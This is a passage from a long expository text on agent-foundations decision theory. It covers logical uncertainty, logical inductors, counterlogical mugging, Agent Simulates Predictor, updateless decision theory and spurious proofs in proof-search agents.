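A separate difficulty is that no program can compute probabilities that obey all the rules of probability and give 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. If a program could, we could use it to go through the sentences of arithmetic in order and add each sentence or its negation to a list, always keeping the probability of the whole list above zero. The list would never contradict the axioms, because anything they refute has probability 0, and it would eventually answer every arithmetical question. But Gödel's and Rosser's work on incompleteness shows that no program can produce such a list. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), we must therefore choose between a distribution that nobody can compute and one that is inconsistent.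 The second looks like the natural choice for an agent that isn't omniscient, but it requires deciding which inconsistencies are tolerable.

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove a stronger result about probabilities that give 1 to every truth of arithmetic, whether or not the axioms prove it. No formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities, so no program can compute them. If a formula could define them, another formula could define arithmetical truth as "having probability 1", which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. Mercier and colleagues then relax the framework and define it by what the axioms prove. Some of the resulting probabilities can be defined in arithmetic, but a program still cannot compute them.

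### Coherence relative to what the agent has worked out

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking noticed that the Dutch book argument depends on which worlds count as possible. He proposed counting the personally possible ones, and Pettigrew builds on this idea. A world is personally possible for an agent at a given time if the agent has not yet ruled it out by observation or any kind of thinking. For example, a world that satisfies the axioms of arithmetic but has only finitely many primes is logically impossible, yet it may be personally possible for someone who has never come across a proof that there are infinitely many primes.

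This changes how we should judge the agent that took 20 cents, because it did not accept a loss that it could see was certain. It loses in every logically possible world, but it hasn't ruled out the logically impossible worlds where the digit is not a 7, and it comes out ahead in those.

Pettigrew derives a norm he calls Personal Probabilism. Each sentence has the value 1 in worlds where it is true and 0 in worlds where it is false. The norm requires the agent's probability for a sentence to be a weighted average of that sentence's values over the agent's personally possible worlds, using the same weights for every sentence.

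Each time an agent works out how sentences are logically related, it rules out some combinations of truth and falsehood, which restricts the probabilities it can assign. Suppose it has opinions about three sentences, A, B and C, where C is "A or B". Before it notices this, all eight combinations are open, and any probabilities are allowed. Once it notices, four combinations remain, and C must be at least as probable as A and as B, but no more probable than their sum. If it then works out that A and B can't both be true, three combinations remain, and the probability of C must equal the sum of the other two.

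Learning a logical fact is therefore much like seeing a coin land, and it needs an updating rule. If the agent already had a probability for the sentence it learns is true, it conditions in the usual way. But an agent may have no sentence for what it learns. For example, before the agent noticed that C was the disjunction of A and B, it had no opinion about that claim. Pettigrew covers this case with a rule called superconditioning. The agent's old probabilities must be a weighted average over worlds, and its new ones must come from conditioning those same weights on the worlds that remain.

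In his worked example, the agent knows what "A or B" means and assigns probabilities of 1/4 to A, 2/3 to B and 3/4 to "A or B". It then learns from a truth table that A and B are not both true.

| | Both true | Only A | Only B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before | 2/12 | 1/12 | 6/12 | 3/12 |
| Weight after | 0 | 1/10 | 6/10 | 3/10 |

The new probabilities are 1/10 for A, 3/5 for B and 7/10 for "A or B". If the agent plans to respond in a way that doesn't fit this pattern, a bookie can offer it bets before and after the lesson that together make it lose money in every world that was personally possible at the start.

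The three old probabilities determine the weights here, but often they don't, and then the rule constrains the new probabilities much less. Suppose the agent gives A, B and C a probability of 1/2 each and then discovers that C is "A or B". Three different responses all satisfy the rule, depending on how the agent had spread its weight over the eight worlds. If it had spread the weight evenly, C rises to 3/4 while A and B stay at 1/2. If half the weight was on the world where all three are true and half on the world where all three are false, nothing changes. If half was on the world where only B is false and half on the world where only B is true, the agent becomes certain that A and C are true and B is false.

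The account also needs to say when ignorance is blameworthy, since otherwise it seems to excuse anyone who never bothers to think. Pettigrew uses a theorem published by I. J. Good in 1967, which gives the expected value of information before a choice. Suppose someone will pay $10 for a correct guess at whether a digit is even. An agent that has not worked it out expects $5 from guessing, and one that works it out first can expect $10. It should do the calculation if the effort costs less than $5. An agent for which all reasoning is free should do all of it, so omniscience survives as an ideal for beings without our limits. (The theorem assumes that each option's payoff depends only on the option and the world. An updateful agent in the counterfactual mugging, whose payoff also depends on what it would do elsewhere, can be better off not looking at the coin.)

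This approach is attractive for an updateless agent because a prior can give an unknown digit of pi an intermediate probability without breaking any rule that applies to the agent. But the prior belongs to a particular stage of thinking, because the set of open worlds keeps shrinking. Pettigrew also leaves aside what he calls the input problem, which is how an agent's reasoning rules worlds out. The norm does not specify starting weights either, so it allows an agent that has ruled out nothing about a digit to give 99% probability to the digit's being a 9, for no reason.

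### Beliefs as market prices

Work on algorithms for mathematical uncertainty has tried to fill that gap. In 2012 Demski proposed looking for a program that keeps revising its probabilities so that they approach a coherent distribution in the limit. Such a program can compute each revision, although no program can compute the final distribution. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) argues that this requirement is too weak, because the program could give a theorem any probability until it finds a proof, and then switch to 1. A better standard has to constrain the probabilities the program assigns before it finds proofs.

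Garrabrant and colleagues use a stock market to describe a bounded reasoner that can learn mathematical facts. Every mathematical sentence has a share, which is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner posts a price for each share every day and must buy or sell at that price. A price of 75 cents means the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 75%.

A deductive process runs alongside the market, proving theorems and never retracting them. By day n, for example, it might have produced every theorem of Peano arithmetic whose proof is at most n characters long. The process is slow, and the reasoner's task is to predict what it will prove before it does so.

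A trader is a program that takes the day number n and the history of prices and issues orders to buy and sell. It must be efficient, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so that a tiny change in price cannot flip it from buying to selling. This condition deals with sentences about the market itself, such as "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents". That sentence is true and worth buying if its price is below 50 cents, and false and worth selling otherwise. A trader that switched abruptly at 50 cents would buy or sell at every price. If its orders vary continuously, there is a price between buying and selling at which it does neither.

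A trader's holdings have a value in each world that is still open, meaning each assignment of truth and falsehood that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything the process has proved so far. These worlds play much the same role as Hacking's. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken across all days and all worlds open on each day, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. This means it makes unlimited profit while risking a bounded loss. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market, and a reasoner whose prices meet it is a logical inductor.

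Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the proof appears, the trader could in principle lose everything it has spent, which is at most $20 if the proof appears on day 40. After that, each new share costs 50 cents and is known to be worth $1, so the trader's profits can grow without limit, and these prices fail the criterion. Traders can also profit from sentences that the process never settles. If the process proves "A or B" but never proves either one alone, and A costs 20 cents and B 30 cents, then ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10 in every open world.

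The criterion is weaker than Hacking's standard in that it allows the reasoner to post foolish prices on a given day, even prices that lose money in every world it still considers possible. It is stronger in that it also depends on how bets turn out over time, so a reasoner that is never caught in a sure loss can still fail if it keeps guessing badly.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists by constructing one. Roughly, for any one trader there are prices at which it makes no trades. The construction lists the efficient traders, combines them into one large trader that includes more of them each day, and sets each day's prices so that this trader has nothing to exploit.

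### A distant digit of pi

A sentence about pi can be quick to write down but very slow to check. On day n, the reasoner might consider a digit so far out that nobody could compute it for a very long time. Garrabrant and colleagues choose the positions using the Ackermann function, which soon outgrows any fixed tower of exponents.

The sentence has ten versions, one for each value the digit could have, and exactly one is true. If the ten prices added up to $1.20, a trader could sell one share of each, collect $1.20 and owe $1 in the end. A trader that could repeat this forever would exploit the market, so the total of the ten prices must approach $1 as the days pass.

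The individual prices also have to converge. Suppose the market keeps pricing "it is a 7" at 15 cents for each new digit. A trader can sell one share, wait until the process has settled that digit, and then sell another on a later digit. It takes in 15 cents each time and pays out $1 about one time in ten, so it gains about 5 cents a share on average. Because it never has more than one unsettled bet, its possible losses stay bounded while its profits grow. If the price stayed at 5 cents, the trader would buy instead. The price on the newest digit must therefore approach 10 cents long before anyone can compute that digit. Once the process settles a digit, the price of its true value goes to $1 and the other nine prices go to zero.

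The argument assumes that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out digits of pi among which 7s are more or less common than one in ten. This is very plausible, but nobody has proved it. If there were such a method, some trader would use it, and the market's prices would have to reflect the pattern.

### What follows from the criterion

The other main results use the same kind of reasoning: if the market failed to learn, some trader could exploit it. For example, prices converge. If the price of a sentence kept swinging below 40 cents and above 60 cents forever, a trader could buy low and sell high, gaining at least 20 cents on every swing.

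The limiting prices are also coherent. The price of every theorem converges to $1, and the price of every sentence that the axioms refute converges to $0. The remaining sentences have limiting prices strictly between $0 and $1, and these obey the rules of probability. This doesn't conflict with the impossibility results, because the program computes each day's prices but not their limit.

Logical inductors also learn patterns before proofs are available. For example, a program might take longer and longer to run and always return 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms cannot prove this in general. Running the program to the end proves it for any particular input. A logical inductor learns to assign a probability near 1 to "on input n, the program returns 0, 1 or 2" by day n, however long the run would take. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy verifying enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's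 unproved claims that he starts to trust the next ones, even when their proofs are far beyond him.

Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that a reasoner who sees every instance of a general claim confirmed should eventually become certain of the claim. No computable method whose beliefs are coherent in the limit can always do this. For any length a program can specify, a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic comes to assign a probability approaching 1 to the claim that no proof up to that length yields a contradiction. But the axioms cannot prove their own consistency, so the probability it assigns to their consistency stays below 1 even in the limit.

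Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor learns to hold accurate beliefs about its own current probabilities and to trust its later beliefs more than its present ones. This self-trust would be useful to an updateless agent that has to leave some thinking for later. But it is weaker than the trust that the tiling theorems need, because those theorems concern the value of a later choice as well as the accuracy of a later belief.

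### Where the guarantees stop

All of these results describe what happens eventually, and the known bounds on how long it takes are poor. The result about pi concerns an endless sequence of digits. If an offer depends on one particular digit and the agent has to answer today, the theorem does not guarantee that today's probability is close to 1/10.

A logical inductor calculates new prices each day, whereas a Bayesian would condition the previous day's probabilities on whatever the deductive process had proved. Its prices can change even when the process proves nothing relevant, because the construction has added more traders. A price can also fall to zero and recover, which is impossible under conditioning. One can still define the probability of A given B by dividing the price of "A and B" by the price of B, but early prices may put the result above 100 percent. If "A and B" cost 12 cents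 on day 17 and B cost only 1 cent, the result would be 1,200 percent. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore cap it at 100 percent. With this definition, conditioning works for the sequence of prices as a whole. They prove that conditioning every day's prices on a sentence produces a logical inductor for the axioms with that sentence added. Later researchers have looked for a version that is Bayesian throughout.

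A logical inductor also makes no decisions, even about what to think about, so it cannot direct its effort to the one digit on which a choice depends. Good's theorem addresses how to choose what to think about, but applying it requires reasonable probabilities for what the calculation will show, and a logical inductor's probabilities are guaranteed to be reasonable only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical.

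A logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything, because changing its prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. A trader can make only a limited profit from finitely many bad days. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of setting every price to zero on day 23. The reasoner then assigns probability zero to every sentence that day, even 1 + 1 = 2, and still meets the criterion. An updateful agent can wait for the prices to improve, but an updateless agent that takes its prior from an early day keeps that day's mistakes.

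## Bets and predictions that turn on mathematics

An agent's early beliefs about mathematics can be badly wrong, so it needs a good reason to keep acting on them after it has learned better. Most of the proposed reasons come from two problems. The first is a version of the counterfactual mugging that uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. In the second, an agent ends up poorer because it can calculate what someone has predicted about it.

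### A digit in place of the coin

Nesov stated the first problem, which later writers call counterlogical mugging, in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (September 2009). In a version with the stakes used so far, Omega looks at a distant digit of pi that the agent has not calculated. If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it is odd, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid had the digit been even. By the time Omega asks, the agent has enough computing power to check the digit and finds that it is even.

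Before the calculation, the agent gives each parity a probability of 1/2, so a policy of paying is worth $45, as it was with the coin, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. The calculation changes only the agent's beliefs. Afterward, the agent gives "even" a probability of 1 and paying looks like a loss of $10, so an updateful agent refuses. If it foresees this and can sign a contract before it calculates, it has the same reason as before to buy one that forces it to pay.

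Vladimir Slepnev made the case for binding oneself more sharply in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012). Suppose a program has to write a successor that will face this mugging and hand back its winnings. The program cannot calculate the digit in time, but the successor can. Only whether the successor pays when asked matters, so by writing it the program accepts or refuses a bet that wins $100 if the digit is odd and loses $10 if it is even. A program willing to bet on uncalculated digits at those odds should therefore write a successor that pays, even though the successor may find the digit's parity as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4. Slepnev found it startling that a reflectively stable agent seems to need a permanent "logical prior" and to keep accepting bargains that benefit worlds it knows to be impossible.

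He was responding to a bargaining problem from Dai, in which a digit of pi has decided which of two agents controls a universe. One agent wants paperclips and the other wants staples. Whichever has control can make 10¹⁰ of the things it wants or 10²⁰ of the things the other wants. Before calculating the digit, both would agree that whichever has control should make what the other wants, since an even chance of 10²⁰ is far better than an even chance of 10¹⁰. But once the paperclip maker has control and has checked the digit, keeping the agreement gets it no paperclips.

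### Who picks the digit

The probability of 1/2 suits a digit about which the agent knows nothing, but not one that Omega chose because it knew the digit was even. An Omega that always chooses this way collects $10 from every agent that pays and never has to give anyone $100. More generally, if a fraction x of the positions Omega would choose hold even digits, a policy of paying is worth 100(1 − x) − 10x = 100 − 110x dollars, which is negative when x exceeds 10/11.

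Omega cannot arrange how a fair coin lands, but it could choose to ask about a digit whose value it already knows. The agent therefore has to know something about how Omega chose the position. Nesov stipulates that Omega's decision to play does not depend on the digit. One could also fix the position by lottery, or agree on it before anyone has calculated the digit.

A participant in the discussion of Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018) described a more troubling Omega, who searches for complicated false statements and asks agents to pay for a reward they receive only if the statement is true. An agent that cannot tell the statements are false, and gives each of them even odds, will pay every time and never gain. It would do better to consider how Omega found them. If Omega's method is equally likely to find true statements, paying can still be part of a good policy, even when the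 agent can see that a particular statement is absurd.

### How Omega predicts

When the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would have done if the digit had been even. In the exchange that led to Nesov's post, another participant argued that the agent doesn't need to ignore its calculation and can adopt the rule "pay only if I calculate that the digit is odd". If the digit is even, the agent keeps its $10. If the digit is odd and Omega simulates the agent, the simulated agent also calculates that the digit is odd and pays.

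Whether this rule works depends on what Omega does to the simulated agent. Suppose that, when the digit is odd, Omega tells the simulated agent that the digit is even but does not change its calculation. An agent following the rule then gets $100 when the digit is odd and loses nothing when it is even, which is better than always paying. If Omega also changes the result of the simulated calculation to "even", the simulated agent refuses to pay, and an agent following the rule gets nothing.

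| Policy | Omega only tells the simulated agent that the digit is even | Omega also changes its calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Pay whatever the calculation shows | $45 | $45 |
| Refuse whatever it shows | $0 | $0 |
| Pay only if it shows an odd digit | $50 | $0 |

Nesov's Omega works in the second way. Nesov imagines the agent as a program containing the line "if the digit is odd, give the money", and Omega tests the program after replacing the condition with "false". Counterlogical mugging is therefore a reason to disregard one's own calculations only if the predictor considers what an agent would do if its calculations came out differently. This requires an account of how such an agent would behave, and Nesov's replacement of one line of code only begins to provide it.

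Dai suggested at the time that an agent could pay this Omega without supposing that the digit might have been different. If Omega alters the calculations of simulated agents, then an agent that has just calculated "even" cannot tell whether the digit is even, or whether it is odd and the agent is a simulation that Omega has altered. If the agent gives these two possibilities equal probability and cares about its real counterpart's money, paying is again worth $45. The same argument came up for the ordinary mugging, except that there the agent doubted what it saw rather than what it calculated. In both cases, the argument fails for an agent that is certain it is the real one.

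### A prediction the agent can calculate

The second problem, Agent Simulates Predictor, is due to Gary Drescher. It is a version of Newcomb's problem with two boxes. The agent cannot see inside the first box. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in it if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The second box holds $1,000. The predictor has little computing power and relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions and how much the agent can compute, rather than simulating the agent. The agent can simulate the predictor in full.

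Suppose the agent runs the simulation and finds out what the predictor has predicted. Its options are then as follows.

| Prediction the agent finds | Take only the closed box | Take both |
|---|---|---|
| Only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Both boxes | $0 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each row, so the agent takes both. The predictor can follow this argument without simulating anything. It concludes that the agent will take both boxes, so it leaves the closed box empty. The agent's simulation correctly shows this, and the agent leaves with $1,000.

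An agent that never ran the simulation could still regard the prediction as depending on its choice. It would take only the closed box, the predictor could foresee this just as easily, and the agent would get $1,000,000. An agent that ran the simulation but had a policy of ignoring the result would get the same amount. The agent that used what it learned gets $999,000 less than either.

UDT as Dai first wrote it falls into this trap, even though it never conditions on observations. The agent learned the output of the predictor's program by calculation rather than observation, so its mathematical intuition gives that output a probability of 1 whichever choice it considers. In Dai's version of the ordinary mugging, paying was worthwhile because Omega was more likely to predict payment if the agent's answer was to pay. Here the two corresponding probabilities are equal, so the agent sees no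 benefit in taking only one box. To avoid the trap, it would have to choose as if it had not yet worked out the prediction.

A weak predictor can be right about a much stronger agent. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski describes two ways to arrange this. In the older version, both search for proofs. The agent can run longer calculations, but the predictor accepts stronger axioms, which let it prove what the agent will do without retracing every step. In Demski's version, both use logical inductors, and the predictor has only the prices from an earlier day. If the problem keeps recurring and the agent settles into one habit, even those early prices come to predict the habit correctly.

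Demski also considers a predictor that fills the closed box in proportion to its confidence that the agent will take only that box. If the agent does so in a share q of cases and the predictor knows q, the agent averages 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − q) dollars, so it does best by always taking only the closed box. If the predictor instead puts in the whole million whenever its confidence is above 95%, the agent can take both boxes in slightly under 5% of cases and average about $50 more than it would by always taking only the closed box.

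No version of the problem works for every agent. An agent that can calculate the prediction could resolve to do the opposite, and then no prediction would be correct. The problem therefore requires an agent whose choice follows from a fairly simple argument, and the agent must have a reason to think that the predictor has found that argument, such as a record of correct predictions.

People also dispute whether the problem is a fair test of a decision theory. In the discussion *Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem*, one participant says that greater predictive power can be a disadvantage among other agents, who may even have reason to get rid of someone who is too rational. That is true of many situations, but the predictor in Drescher's problem rewards any agent it expects to take one box, however clever the agent is. The payoff depends only on the choice and the prediction of it,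 and by that standard the problem is fair. The same participant thinks a decision theory could handle it well.

A 2011 game by Slepnev has the same structure but no predictor of the usual kind. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* recounts it from a 2015 paper by Soares and Fallenstein. A human and an agent that follows UDT each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human completely. A human who knows this can write 9, since the agent will predict the 9 and its best reply is then 1. The human gets 9 and the agent gets 1, even though only the agent can simulate its opponent.

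### Gains for oneself and gains elsewhere

Drescher's problem, Agent Simulates Predictor, makes a stronger case for ignoring calculations than counterlogical mugging does. Demski (2018) distinguishes the two by who benefits. In Drescher's problem, the agent that ignores its calculation gets the million itself. In the mugging, the agent that pays loses $10, and the benefit goes to a version of itself that it no longer believes exists. Whether paying was a good policy depends on the odds the agent started with.

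A reader objected that the benefit goes to another version of the agent in both cases. An agent that has calculated that the closed box is empty does not fill it by taking it. Demski agreed, but said the cases differ in whether the agent's choice can rule out the bad situation. If the agent would take only the closed box, a correct predictor will not have left it empty, so the agent never faces an empty box. In the mugging, an even digit leads Omega to ask the agent for $10 whatever its policy is, so no policy rules that situation out. Committing to pay is therefore a gamble between two possibilities, and someone has to supply the odds.

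It is therefore consistent to want to be updateless in Drescher's problem but not in the mugging. Demski mentions a proposal called asymptotic decision theory that gets the gain in problems like Drescher's but not in the mugging, and he doubts that any natural theory would do the reverse. Slepnev's argument about successors is still a reason to want updatelessness in both, because an agent expecting a counterlogical mugging tomorrow would rewrite itself today to pay.

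### The case for treating a digit like a coin

That argument does not depend on where the uncertainty comes from. When the agent writes its successor, it faces an even bet that is worth the same whether a coin or a digit will settle it. In an example from the discussion under Slepnev's post, an empirical fact is written on a piece of paper in a safe, and anyone who solves a certain mathematical problem can work out the combination. Someone who has not solved the problem seems to be ignorant of the empirical fact and the mathematics in the same way, so it would be strange if they had to use different rules for betting on the two.

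Nesov brings the cases closer together by letting a coin decide which of two digits of pi Omega asks about. The 10,000th digit after the decimal point is 8 and the next is 5. The mugging is then an ordinary one, and the agent could know both digits in advance and still want to commit. He concludes that it is a mistake to think a coin could have landed either way but a mathematical truth could not have been different. For an agent making a decision, what "could" happen is whatever it has to consider in order to decide.

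But choosing the position at random changes the other branch. In the branch where the coin lands differently, Omega asks about a different digit, and every digit of pi keeps its actual value. In counterlogical mugging itself, the same digit has a different value in the other branch.

### Reasons to doubt the analogy

There is no such branch in the sense that a coin might have landed tails. Even an agent that cares about how things might have gone need not care about ways they could never have gone. One commenter on Slepnev's post thought that talk of caring about false mathematical statements confused descriptions with what they describe. An agent can care about mathematical structures, but a false statement about pi does not describe another structure in which pi is different.

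The same discussion contains a more technical version of the worry. An updateless agent starts with a fixed collection of possible worlds and judges each policy across all of them. When it makes an ordinary observation, it learns only where it is in that collection, so it can keep its evaluation of the policies. But it can learn from a calculation that some of the worlds were never possible, or that they work differently than it supposed. It then has reason to think its original evaluation was mistaken, and on this view it should probably not pay.

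A reader of Nesov's post asked whether he would still pay if Omega's question were whether 0 is even. Nesov replied that the cases differed in degree, since the evenness of 0 is connected to nearly everything an agent knows and would be much harder to vary than a remote digit of pi. A comment under Slepnev's post suggests an answer that is easier to accept, which is that an agent that has always known that 0 is even never had a reason to commit to paying, because it was never uncertain about it.

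This makes the verdict depend on what the agent knew when it would have committed. For a coin, the natural time is just before the toss. Demski doubts that mathematics has any such natural point, and asks how many tests an agent should apply before deciding whether to bet that a large number is prime. For example, Omega might ask for $10 if 1,000,527,353 is composite and give $100 if it is prime, on the usual terms. About one in 21 numbers of this size is prime, and the proportion is higher among those that pass simple tests.

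| What the agent has worked out | Chance that the number is prime | Value of a policy of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Only its size | 4.8% | −$4.70 |
| It is odd | 9.7% | $0.60 |
| It is not a multiple of 3 either | 14.5% | $5.90 |
| It is not a multiple of 5 either | 18.1% | $9.90 |
| It is 7 × 142,932,479 | 0% | −$10.00 |

An agent that commits after one glance refuses to pay, one that commits after a few seconds pays, and one that thinks a little longer before committing refuses again. Each follows the best policy according to its beliefs at some earlier stage, and the idea of being updateless gives no reason to prefer any particular stage.

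A digit also differs from a coin toss because the agent might be one clever step from working it out, whereas it knows that no amount of thinking will tell it how a coin will land. In the discussion of Demski's 2018 post, one participant modelled this with an agent that looks only for short proofs, a predictor that looks for medium ones, and a mathematical coin that takes a long proof to settle. The agent pays, but it does so because it can prove what follows from paying and cannot prove what follows from refusing. To prove the latter as well, it would have to rule out a medium proof of the coin's value, which it cannot do with short proofs. Someone replied that a logical inductor could learn from experience that certain problems are hard, much as cryptographers assume they are. That seems right, though an agent relying on experience must reason for some time before it can commit.

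Omega's method is also harder to apply to a digit of pi than to a coin. The coin appears in the agent's mind as one observation, which Omega can easily replace, but the digit may enter into the agent's reasoning in many places. Coin tosses follow no pattern, whereas *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* points out that pi has a very short description, so a sufficiently powerful system for predicting patterns has pi's later digits built into its probabilities, even if nobody has told it which mathematical theory it is dealing with.

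*Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018) argues that counterlogical mugging is unfair. Two agents could both pay only if they calculate that the digit is odd. One uses a routine that Omega recognises and alters. The other disguises the same calculation, so Omega misses it. If the digit is odd, Omega expects the first agent to refuse and gives it nothing, but expects the second to pay and gives it $100. The agents would make the same choice in any situation they could really face, yet Omega pays them differently because of how their calculations are written. The post concludes that such problems have more to do with controlling the predictor's computation than with caring about impossible worlds. An agent that knows Omega's method may still gain by committing to pay, but its reason would be how Omega makes predictions.

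In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai writes that he is no longer sure UDT is on the right track. UDT looked like a clear advance at first because it seemed to solve several problems at once, and nobody yet knew how long the remaining ones would stay open. His list of open problems includes how an agent should reason about the consequences of outputs it does not give, and how people, who cannot read their own source code, could use the theory at all. He also says it is unclear how the most obvious way of being updateless about logic could be made to work.

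He connects this last doubt with commitment races, in which each agent gains by binding itself before it learns about the others. In Slepnev's number game, the human does well by settling on 9 without simulating the agent. If the agent also settles on 9 without simulating the human, the total is 18 and neither gets anything. When agents can predict each other by calculation, they race to commit at an earlier stage of reasoning, which need not be earlier in time. One researcher replied to Dai that later work on learning agents supports UDT's recommendations in many cases, even if none of the early formal versions was right. Dai answered that promising approaches to philosophical problems often run into new obstacles, and that he was reluctant to become much more confident in UDT based on such early work.

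## What would have followed from a different choice

Dai's question about outputs an agent does not give affects every version of UDT, because UDT ranks outputs by what follows from each. The agent is a fixed program, so if it returns *a* on some input, then "it returns *b* on that input" is mathematically false, like "7 is even", and no chance event could have made it true. UDT still has to assign *b* a value so that the agent can compare it with *a*.

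A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would be true if a computation had an output different from its actual one. Philosophers call any conditional that starts from an impossibility a "counterpossible." Some counterpossibles seem plainly right. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, mention the conjecture that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. It would be sensible to say that the encryption protecting the internet would fail if this conjecture were true, even after somebody had proved it false. But in standard logic a falsehood implies everything, so the same assumption also implies that the encryption would hold, and logic alone gives no reason to prefer either conclusion.

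Followers of CDT avoid the difficulty by imagining that only the agent's physical act and its effects change, so they defect against a twin. In Soares and Fallenstein's version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, the twins are identical programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0. A UDT agent instead imagines a different output for the algorithm that both programs run, and so compares 2 with 1. That seems the right comparison, but it requires supposing something false about one algorithm while keeping the rest of mathematics usable.

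### Searching for proofs

One version of UDT avoids saying what a falsehood would bring about by asking only what the agent can prove. It replaces Dai's "mathematical intuition" with a search for formal proofs. Early work on the idea, under the name ambient decision theory, emphasised that an agent can determine what a fixed mathematical definition refers to, because the definition may contain the agent's own program.

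Soares and Fallenstein's version takes a list of possible outcomes, ordered from best to worst, and a list of actions. Starting with the best outcome, it checks for each action whether Peano arithmetic proves "if the agent's program returns this action, the environment's program returns this outcome". It returns the first action for which a proof exists. If it never finds one, it returns the first action on the list.

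In the dilemma between twins, the agent first looks for a proof that some action yields 3. There is none, because the twin always takes the same action. The agent then looks for a proof that some action yields 2, finds one for cooperating, and cooperates. It doesn't need to be told where its twin is, because the environment's code contains the agent's program twice and any proof about the outcome has to take both copies into account.

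To check whether a proof exists, the method needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any given program will ever stop. Soares and Fallenstein accept this drawback because they want to define the best choice, not write a program that can run. A more practical objection is that an action may be excellent even if the agent can prove nothing about its result, either because the environment involves chance or because other agents in it are searching for proofs about this agent. The most serious problem, however, comes from what the agent can prove.

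### Five dollars or ten

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. In the version in *Embedded Agency*, the agent knows its own code and the code of its universe, which returns 5 if the agent takes the $5 and 10 if it takes the $10. The agent searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. If the search is long enough, the agent always finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though it seems that no such proof could exist.

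The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. According to the theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P" only for sentences P that it also proves. For example, if it proved "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that 0 = 1 is unprovable, which is Gödel's result that it cannot prove its own consistency.

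Let P be "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". Suppose P is provable. The agent will find the proof, see that $5 is more than $0, and take the $5. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because a conditional in formal logic is true whenever its first part is false, and the agent does not take the $10. So if P is provable, P is true. This argument uses only the code of the agent and the universe, so Peano arithmetic can prove its conclusion. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable, so the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

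Writers on the subject call this a spurious proof. It contains no mistake, and the agent believes nothing false. "If I take the $10, I get $0" is true in logic's sense of "if", but it doesn't describe what would happen if the agent took the money. Searching for longer doesn't help, because it only makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

Benja Fallenstein first noticed the danger, and Slepnev worked out an example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). His agent receives a proof from a separate routine, checks it, and takes an action if the proof is valid and shows that action to be best. The routine looks only for a proof that a particular bad action is best. By Löb's theorem it finds one, and the agent gets 5 units of utility when it could have had 10. So even if every argument the agent receives is valid, whoever selects the arguments can still make it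 choose badly.

A spurious proof can mislead the agent even if nobody intends it to. Suppose the universe does a long calculation before it pays out the 10. The natural proof that the good action yields 10 has to follow that calculation, but the spurious proof can skip it, because it shows only that the agent never takes the good action. A search that starts with short proofs may then find the spurious one first. Slepnev adds that if the calculation ended in 0 instead of 10, the agent could choose correctly for the same bad reason.

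### Patches for the proof search

The order of the search matters. In the simple five-and-ten problem, an agent that looks for any proofs about its actions, shortest first, takes the $10 because it can read each bill's value from the universe's code. Slepnev's long calculation shows why this method isn't reliable.

Soares and Fallenstein's search is safer because it goes through outcomes, best first, instead of proof lengths. Suppose the axioms prove only truths, and they prove that the agent does not take some action. They then also prove that this action leads to the best outcome, since a false assumption implies anything. The agent would therefore take either this action or another one proven to lead to the best outcome. It can't take this one, because the axioms would then have proved something false. So it takes the other and gets the best outcome, since what the axioms proved about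 that action is true. This means that either the agent gets the best outcome or there is no action it can prove it won't take, in which case no spurious proof of this kind exists.

The protection covers only an agent that applies the method to itself, but a correct account of what follows from a choice should also work for other agents' choices. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always returns "Low", in an environment that pays 3 for "High", 2 for "Medium" and 1 for "Low". If someone uses the method to find out what would have been best for this program, and the method checks Medium before High, it reports that Medium is best. This happens because the axioms prove that the program does not return Medium, and therefore that returning Medium would pay 3.

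Another patch has the agent check, before comparing utilities, whether the axioms prove that it will not take some action. If they do, it immediately takes that action. This is usually called "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev applies the rule to an agent in Newcomb's problem. The universe's code is enough to prove that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000. Suppose the axioms also proved that taking one box pays $42. Together, the two results for one box would prove that the agent doesn't take one box, and the chicken rule would then make it take one box. This cannot happen if the axioms prove only truths, so the only provable payoffs are the correct ones and the agent takes one box.

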